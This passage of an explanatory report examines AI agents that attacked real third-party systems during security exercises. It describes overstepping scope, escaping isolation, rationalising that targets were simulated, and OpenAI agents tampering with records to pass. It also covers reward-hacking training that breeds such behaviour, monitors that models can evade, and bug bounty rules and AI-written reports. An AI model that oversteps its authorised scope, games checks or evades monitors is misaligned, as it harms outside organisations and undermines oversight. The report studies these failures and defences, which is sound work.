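| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Decided it was on a copy of the internet, later saw its mistake and stopped |
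| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Tried to abandon the task but had no way to do so |

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. Early in the run it reasoned that publishing the package there would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' calendars showed the year 2026. When outside systems began installing the package, it took them for a scripted part of the exercise. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model then got into more of that company's infrastructure. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised this was no longer an exercise, since the model had even looked for money to pay for a phone number.

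When Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, it attacked a real company with the same name. It identified the company as real but almost never questioned whether it had permission to attack. Anthropic later reran parts of these attempts with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model went ahead much less often.

The internal research model spent a long time testing whether it was on the real internet and concluded, against most of the evidence, that it was on a full replica. Later it noticed that the machine it had broken into had no connection to the exercise and stopped. In July Anthropic presented this decision as an encouraging sign that newer models behave better. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack in most cases, so stopping may have been luck.

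CNN reported in August that a model from Meta had also broken into another company's systems during a test. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had got into the systems of three companies. Meta and Google both confirmed the events.

The organisations that these models attacked had not agreed to the tests and did not benefit from them. Anthropic tried to contact the companies in its first three cases, and the two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

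### Faulty tests, recklessness and misalignment

In July Anthropic blamed its incidents more on how the tests were set up and run than on the models' behaviour. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar similarly treats the OpenAI case as mainly a failure of containment. They are right that better isolation would have prevented the harm. The test set-up explains more of Anthropic's cases than of OpenAI's, because Claude reached the internet through a connection someone had left open, while OpenAI's agents had to break through their isolation.

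A faulty set-up gives a model the opportunity to attack an outsider, but it doesn't explain why the model does so. In September Anthropic withdrew its first judgement, admitting that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the incidents to two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

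The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of what it had seen during the attack, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely than the original to judge that the systems were real. Anthropic also reran the attack with more signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. If it had attacked only because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it more careful.

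Another case with Mythos 5 also suggests that the set-up was not the whole explanation. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AISI reported unauthorised actions by the model on the live internet in August. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

Developers call a model misaligned when it behaves in ways they didn't intend, even if it has no secret plan. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had goals beyond its exercise, worked with other agents or hid what it did. OpenAI's agents did work together and tamper with records, which makes that case more serious, but they too were trying to get a passing score. Both companies' models were therefore misaligned, and their misalignment took the form of recklessness.

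OpenAI's investigation suggests how training could produce this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent took administrator control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that agents were more likely to join the improvised message board the longer they worked on a task.

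Anthropic tested the same idea by training a model on 80 flawed environments in which it could get rewards by cheating. In simulations, the trained model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems. The model misbehaved less before this training. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can cause such behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents. Anthropic looked for a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and didn't find one.

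Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, "where Claude is not being instructed to conduct a cyberattack". Penetration testers give that instruction as part of their job, so this assurance doesn't cover their work. Impossible tasks are also normal in security work. If a hospital has secured its booking system well, a tester's agent may find no way in and should report that. An agent that has learned to treat failure as unacceptable may attack the hospital's software supplier instead.

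Approved defenders could face this problem today, because Mythos 5 also runs without cyber safeguards for Anthropic's partners. Anthropic wrote in August that it was preparing guidance for these partners based on the rules it had just set for testing companies.

### GPT-6 Cyber and tests of scope

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope a researcher sets. 凤凰网 reported that the model overstepped in 0.07% of OpenAI's test cases without special instructions, down from 5.51% for the previous cyber model.

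If each job carried a 0.07% risk of an overstep, a company that ran 1,000 jobs would have about a 50% chance of at least one. The risk may be lower in ordinary jobs than in tests, because testers often design cases to tempt a model into breaking the rules.

Clear instructions seem to help a great deal. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models attack out-of-scope systems while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran models with the software and instructions of Codex, its coding agent, which encourage them to stay within bounds. This could reduce the rate of out-of-scope attacks to less than 1% of the rate with the bare research prompt.

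Anthropic got less encouraging results from a simulated exercise it built so that the only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so they might be more careful on a real network. But Mythos 5 had wrongly made the same statement on the real internet.

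OpenAI also reports a large improvement in its general-purpose models. According to OpenAI figures quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. The 48% is far above the previous cyber model's 5.51%, but the tests may have differed as well as the models. A rate of overstepping means little unless we know how strong an incentive the test gave the model to overstep.

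One of OpenAI's tests presents a temptation similar to the one in July. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls it "Declining to Exploit a Honeypot During Difficult ExploitGym Problems". A honeypot is a decoy that looks worth attacking, so the test offers a model a forbidden shortcut on a hard task. The test is sensible, but a model that has trained on similar situations may learn to avoid that kind of decoy without becoming more careful in general.

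OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This improvement is much smaller than the fall from 48% to zero. Socket also points to outside tests in which Astra invented fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on open-source software maintainers. Sometimes it asked for permission and then continued without getting an answer.

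Such tests are hard to interpret because a model may recognise that it is in one. It may be more careful than usual if it suspects that someone is checking its behaviour, or, like Mythos 5, less careful if it thinks that nothing around it is real. Its score could therefore overstate or understate how well it behaves in real work.

Monitoring can catch some of what training misses. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use by outside customers for signs of misalignment. However, Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to try. When Anthropic ran its new monitors on the old incidents, one type, which read the models' reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. Anthropic's live monitors,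 which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

Monitoring is easier when the monitor has a list of permitted targets, because it can check each action against the list without relying on the agent's explanation. Anthropic now asks testing companies to use such a monitor and to end any run that leaves the permitted scope. This catches an agent that disobeys an honest user, but not a dishonest user who has put someone else's systems on the list.

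### Following a scope that a model can't verify

An agent can check whether a machine is on its list of permitted targets without knowing who owns the machine, but only if the list identifies machines precisely. A company's name isn't precise enough. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Internet addresses are better, although they can be reassigned.

The wording of the limits matters as well. Claude's prompts included the factual claim "You do not have internet access". When Claude found that it could reach the internet, it had to decide whether the claim was wrong or the internet was fake, and only the second conclusion let it continue without thinking it was doing something wrong. An instruction like "You should not access the internet" applies whether the internet is real or not. Anthropic now recommends instructions of this kind, and wants every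 test prompt to name the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries.

An agent that is still unsure whether its target is real should compare the harm from each possible mistake. Suppose that abandoning a simulated exercise wastes $200 of computing, while breaking into a real company does $100,000 of damage. An agent that is 99% sure it is in a simulation should still stop, because continuing would cause $1,000 of expected damage and save at most $200. Mythos 5 did almost the opposite and stopped only when it had unambiguous proof that its surroundings were real.

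A human penetration tester can't fully verify a scope either, because even a signed agreement relies on the client's word that it has the right to allow the test. A careful tester who finds a machine that the agreement doesn't cover, or that seems to belong to someone else, leaves it alone and calls the client. The tester also has a strong personal reason to do this, since attacking the wrong company could lead to prosecution.

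An agent has no career to lose, but its operators can copy other parts of this arrangement. They can give it a person to ask and make it wait for an answer. Astra's behaviour in the outside tests shows why something other than the model has to enforce the wait. Operators also need to give the agent a way to give up, which the early version of Opus 4.6 lacked. They can restrict its network connection to the listed machines, so that a mistake about scope doesn't immediately become an attack on a third party. OpenAI's agents got past restrictions of this kind, so a cautious operator would also want a live monitor.

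Anthropic also asks testing companies to confirm that each exercise has a solution before they give it to an agent. A penetration tester can't confirm beforehand that there is a way into a client's network, because the test is meant to find that out.

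## Bug bounty rules when AI finds the flaws

A penetration tester gets permission from the client who hired them. In a bug bounty, an organisation publishes rules that allow any outsider to test its systems, and offers to pay those who follow the rules and report a flaw. Organisations wrote these rules for human researchers, but AI agents can now test thousands of systems at once and produce more reports than the staff can read.

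### What a bounty programme permits

Suppose the hospital with the flawed booking program opens a bounty. Its scope might list the booking website and the patient app but leave out the machines on the wards. Even within that scope, the rules might forbid actions such as flooding the site with traffic, tricking staff into revealing passwords or keeping patients' data. Researchers have to report a flaw privately and prove it without doing damage, for example by fetching letters only from their own test accounts.

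In return, the hospital offers safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. The promise covers only what the hospital controls, so if another company hosts part of the website, the hospital can't give permission on that company's behalf. Some organisations run a vulnerability disclosure programme, which has similar rules but usually no payment.

Researchers need this permission mainly for live systems. Anyone can download an open-source program such as curl and test it on their own machine without asking. For such a project, the rules mostly protect the time of the people who read the reports.

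### The law behind safe harbour

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a federal crime to access computers without authorization. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. It defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the findings mainly to make that kind of system safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any charge under the Act.

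The DOJ's charging policy binds only federal prosecutors. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the policy doesn't affect civil claims under the CFAA, so researchers can't rely on it to protect them from liability. A bounty programme's safe harbour reduces the risk of a civil suit, because the company most likely to sue promises not to. Neither protection binds state prosecutors or courts in other countries.

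The department has since moved its announcement to an archive with a warning that the contents may be outdated, but this doesn't show that the policy itself has changed. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that the order of 2 June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing criminal laws against AI-facilitated cybercrime. The order doesn't in itself withdraw the protection for good-faith research, but it may make prosecutors more interested in a case where someone's agent attacked the wrong company.

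The 2022 policy focuses on people who had no authorization or who knew about a restriction and ignored it. An operator whose agent strayed out of scope could say they didn't know. That defence seems weaker if the operator left the agent unsupervised, because good-faith research has to be designed to avoid harm. A court could punish only the person or company behind the agent. A bounty programme can likewise act only against the account that submits the work, as one programme did with the start-up XBOW.

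### XBOW's climb up the leaderboard

XBOW sells an AI agent that does penetration tests. In June 2025 the company announced that the agent had reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform that hosts many organisations' bounty programmes. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* reports nearly 1,060 submissions and gives the outcomes of 1,044.

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
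| Accepted but not resolved | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative only | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

XBOW also writes that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real, actionable problem, but by its own figures they had accepted 433 (49%) of the 886 reports with a decision. Duplicates usually describe real flaws that someone else reported first, and counting them as correct raises the share to 72%. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* gives a total of 285 vulnerabilities, which matches none of XBOW's categories and may cover a different period.

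XBOW's leaderboard position partly reflects volume, since the agent can scan thousands of web applications at once and a human can't. The position therefore doesn't show that XBOW finds flaws that good human researchers miss. But over 90 days, programme owners rated 296 of its 885 findings as high or critical severity.

XBOW's claim that the agent "requires no human input" is also too strong. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting*, XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, explains that a person has to choose the target and may supply login details. HackerOne also requires people to validate AI-generated reports, and XBOW's security team reviewed every report before submission. XBOW doesn't say how many findings the team rejected, so the agent's own error rate could be much worse than the table suggests.

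XBOW ran automatic checks before the human review. For example, it tested for flaws that let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser by opening the page in an automated browser and checking whether the code ran. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, the NYU professor who leads the work, prefers such fixed tests and advises people "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability".

The agent had more trouble with the programmes' rules. Many of the 209 "informative" reports went to programmes that exclude certain kinds of flaw, such as those in other companies' software. XBOW had used language models and some manual work to extract the rules from the programmes' pages, which weren't always machine-readable. One programme that didn't allow automatic scanners removed XBOW.

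### Why curl stopped paying for reports

curl had the opposite problem, because nobody was attacking its systems and the trouble came from what people sent. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, described the process in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Seven experienced maintainers assessed each report, which could take several of them hours or days. The programme had received almost 600 reports in six years and was getting three or four a week.

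During 2025 more and more of these reports were AI-written and described flaws that didn't exist. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reports that in January 2026 seven arrived within 16 hours, and none identified a vulnerability. Curl had already received 20 that year. It stopped the bounty at the end of the month, explaining that payment gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

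The curl project moved its reports to the code-hosting site GitHub, found this unsuitable and returned to HackerOne in March, still without paying for reports. The number of reports fell only briefly. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that the made-up ones had almost disappeared. The team was confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI reports became common. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026).

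The end of payment may not explain the better quality, because the models were improving at the same time. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Ending payment didn't keep the number of reports down either. The software company Elastic, which still had a bounty programme on HackerOne, received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the two previous years combined. Reports increased with and without payment, probably because finding flaws had become so easy.

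Stenberg now defends AI-assisted reports against people who tell him to ignore them. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he writes that curl had received hundreds of reports in recent months, that every one involved AI, and that they were typically correct. Ignoring a real flaw because an AI found it would leave users exposed. He still complains that the reports are far too long and that the models are bad at telling an ordinary bug from a vulnerability, though he adds that human reporters are bad at this too.

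The 45 reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner illustrate that last problem. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg says the team classed five as low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs, and three as not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. In total, 41 reports (91%) identified real defects, but only five (11%) identified vulnerabilities. curl had recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, so it might have accepted a few more of the reports as vulnerabilities earlier in the year.

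The improvement hasn't made life easier for the maintainers, because a correct report takes them more work than a made-up one. In May, Stenberg spent almost all his working days on security reports, and he wrote that his wife had expressed concern about his hours for the first time.

### New rules for AI-assisted reports

HackerOne requires a human to validate AI findings, which makes someone responsible for each report. curl's current policy similarly asks reporters to explain a flaw briefly in their own "human voice" instead of pasting in long AI-generated text. A reporter who has to do this is more likely to notice if the report makes no sense.

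Asking reporters to disclose their use of AI is less useful now. Stenberg notes that reporters rarely name the model and that the team doesn't care. A disclosure could help a team decide which reports to treat with suspicion when few involved AI, but it can't if they all do.

Requiring a working demonstration of each bug still helps, though less than before. Producing one used to take skill, but Stenberg says it now takes "just a prompt or two". The requirement would still have stopped many of the invented reports of 2025, because a demonstration shows that the bug exists. It doesn't show that the bug matters, however. Many recent reports combine curl's options in ways no real application would, and these reports can also include a working demonstration.

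Requiring proof also disadvantages honest researchers with ordinary accounts, because the strictest safeguards can block a demonstration as well as an attack. A programme that rejects reports without a working exploit favours people with verified access or an open-weight model.

Platforms could also limit people who repeatedly send bad reports. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) asks for systems that let a project ban abusive users, restrict how many reports a new account can send, and publish every closed report, including the wrong ones. Publication would embarrass people who send bad reports, which matters more when there is no payment to withhold.

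Elastic uses its own AI agents to assess incoming reports. The system costs about $2 a report. It agreed with human engineers on 85% of 764 reports with known outcomes and disagreed on about 115. Those could be harmless reports that it passed on or real flaws that it dismissed, and dismissing a real flaw is much more serious. Elastic tuned the system on its whole collection of over 3,300 reports. If that collection included the 764, the system may do worse on new reports.

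### Deadlines when flaws arrive together

A disclosure deadline normally starts when the developer receives a report, regardless of how many others arrive that day. curl could probably meet Anthropic's new 45-day deadline for less serious flaws, since it dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems from the scanner within 13 days. A volunteer who can fix two a week would need more than 20 weeks to fix all 41, so about 28 would become public without a fix after 45 days.

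The finder could send the most serious flaws first and hold back the rest until the maintainer catches up. This would avoid publishing unfixed flaws, but it would create a backlog like Project Glasswing's.

curl has chosen to give up secrecy for minor flaws. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg announced that from 26 October people should report flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub. More volunteers can then help to assess and fix them. Over 90% of recent submissions had turned out to be below high severity, so the change affects nearly all of the work.

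Stenberg admits this gives attackers slightly more time to use a flaw. Recent versions of curl have come out about eight weeks apart, so a flaw reported just after a release could be public for nearly two months before users get the fix. The risk seems acceptable for flaws that hardly anyone could exploit. As of May, the project hadn't published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023, and it still handles high and critical reports privately.

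Valsorda (2026), an open-source maintainer, questions whether security reports deserve special treatment. Projects used to give reporters quick answers and credit because the reporters offered rare knowledge and kept it secret until a fix was ready. Valsorda argues that maintainers and attackers can now get the same knowledge by running a model themselves. The argument is convincing for flaws that any current model finds in an afternoon, but much less so for a flaw that only one model or one expert can find, since keeping that flaw secret still protects users.

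Deadlines also work only if somebody is there to meet them. Throughout July, curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports. Someone warned them that, under the CVE rules, organisations that assign CVE entries must respond within 72 hours to some critical flaws. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) reports that no such case came up and that the break did the team a great deal of good, but that it is too early to know whether attackers gained anything. A less well-tested project might have had a critical flaw to handle during the break.

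### The US government's clearinghouse

If ten researchers run similar models on the same program, its maintainers may get the same report ten times. Nearly a quarter of the XBOW reports that had received a decision were duplicates. The executive order of 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) tried to reduce this waste by giving the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that choose to take part. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate who scans what, check the flaws they find and decide which to fix first.

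The White House (2026) announced in July that the clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle, had begun taking in and prioritising flaws. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that Gold Eagle doesn't replace existing disclosure programmes. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, tells people to keep using its older system, VINCE, for traditional reports. The clearinghouse's tasks don't include giving outsiders permission to test a system, so a researcher still needs the owner's consent.

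Experts doubt that Gold Eagle can do all the government has promised. Luta Security, a company that advises on disclosure programmes, argues that it can prevent duplicate searches only among its participants, and that independent researchers and attackers will keep scanning. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports similar criticism, but also the view that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

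Companies may hesitate to take part. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reports a lawyer's warning that banks submitting their flaws could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits. A bounty's safe harbour doesn't remove this risk, because it protects only the researchers who report flaws.

### What an agent could read from a scope file

An organisation could publish its bounty rules in a file that software can read reliably. A single field could state whether the programme allows automated tools, which could prevent mistakes such as XBOW's removal. The benefit grows with the number of targets. If an agent tests 100,000 addresses and misreads the rules for 0.1% of them, it probes 100 systems without permission.

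| Rule | What the file could state | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Exact addresses and apps, with exclusions | Whether a listed system still belongs to the organisation |
| Methods | Banned techniques, maximum requests per minute | Whether an unusual action amounts to a banned one |
| Proof | Use test accounts, stop after one record | Whether a demonstration could damage a live system |
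| Reports | Where to send them, how many per week | Whether a bug is a vulnerability, and how serious |
| Disclosure | The normal deadline | Whether the developer deserves more time |
| Safe harbour | The exact promise | Whether an honest mistake falls within it |

An agent could follow most of the middle column today, but it would have difficulty when the file is incomplete or out of date. XBOW expanded the programmes' lists by looking for subdomains, the smaller sites under an organisation's main web address. A hospital might list all its subdomains as permitted and forget that an outside company runs one of them. An agent that notices another company's name on the login page should stop and ask, even though the file allows the test.

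Deciding what to report is harder to automate. Mythos Preview listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, and the curl team took hours to reduce them to one. Three of the other four were behaviour that curl's documentation already described, so an agent could have ruled them out by reading more carefully. The fourth was an ordinary bug, but deciding that depended on the maintainers' view of how people use the program.

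A scope file could also help AI developers decide which users to assist. Anthropic's access terms count independent bounty research as permitted internal use, but Anthropic doesn't check each target. If the model fetched the scope file from the target's own website, it would have the owner's statement that testing is allowed, which is better evidence than the user's claim. The permission would still cover everyone, including a thief who follows the rules until he finds a flaw and then sells it.
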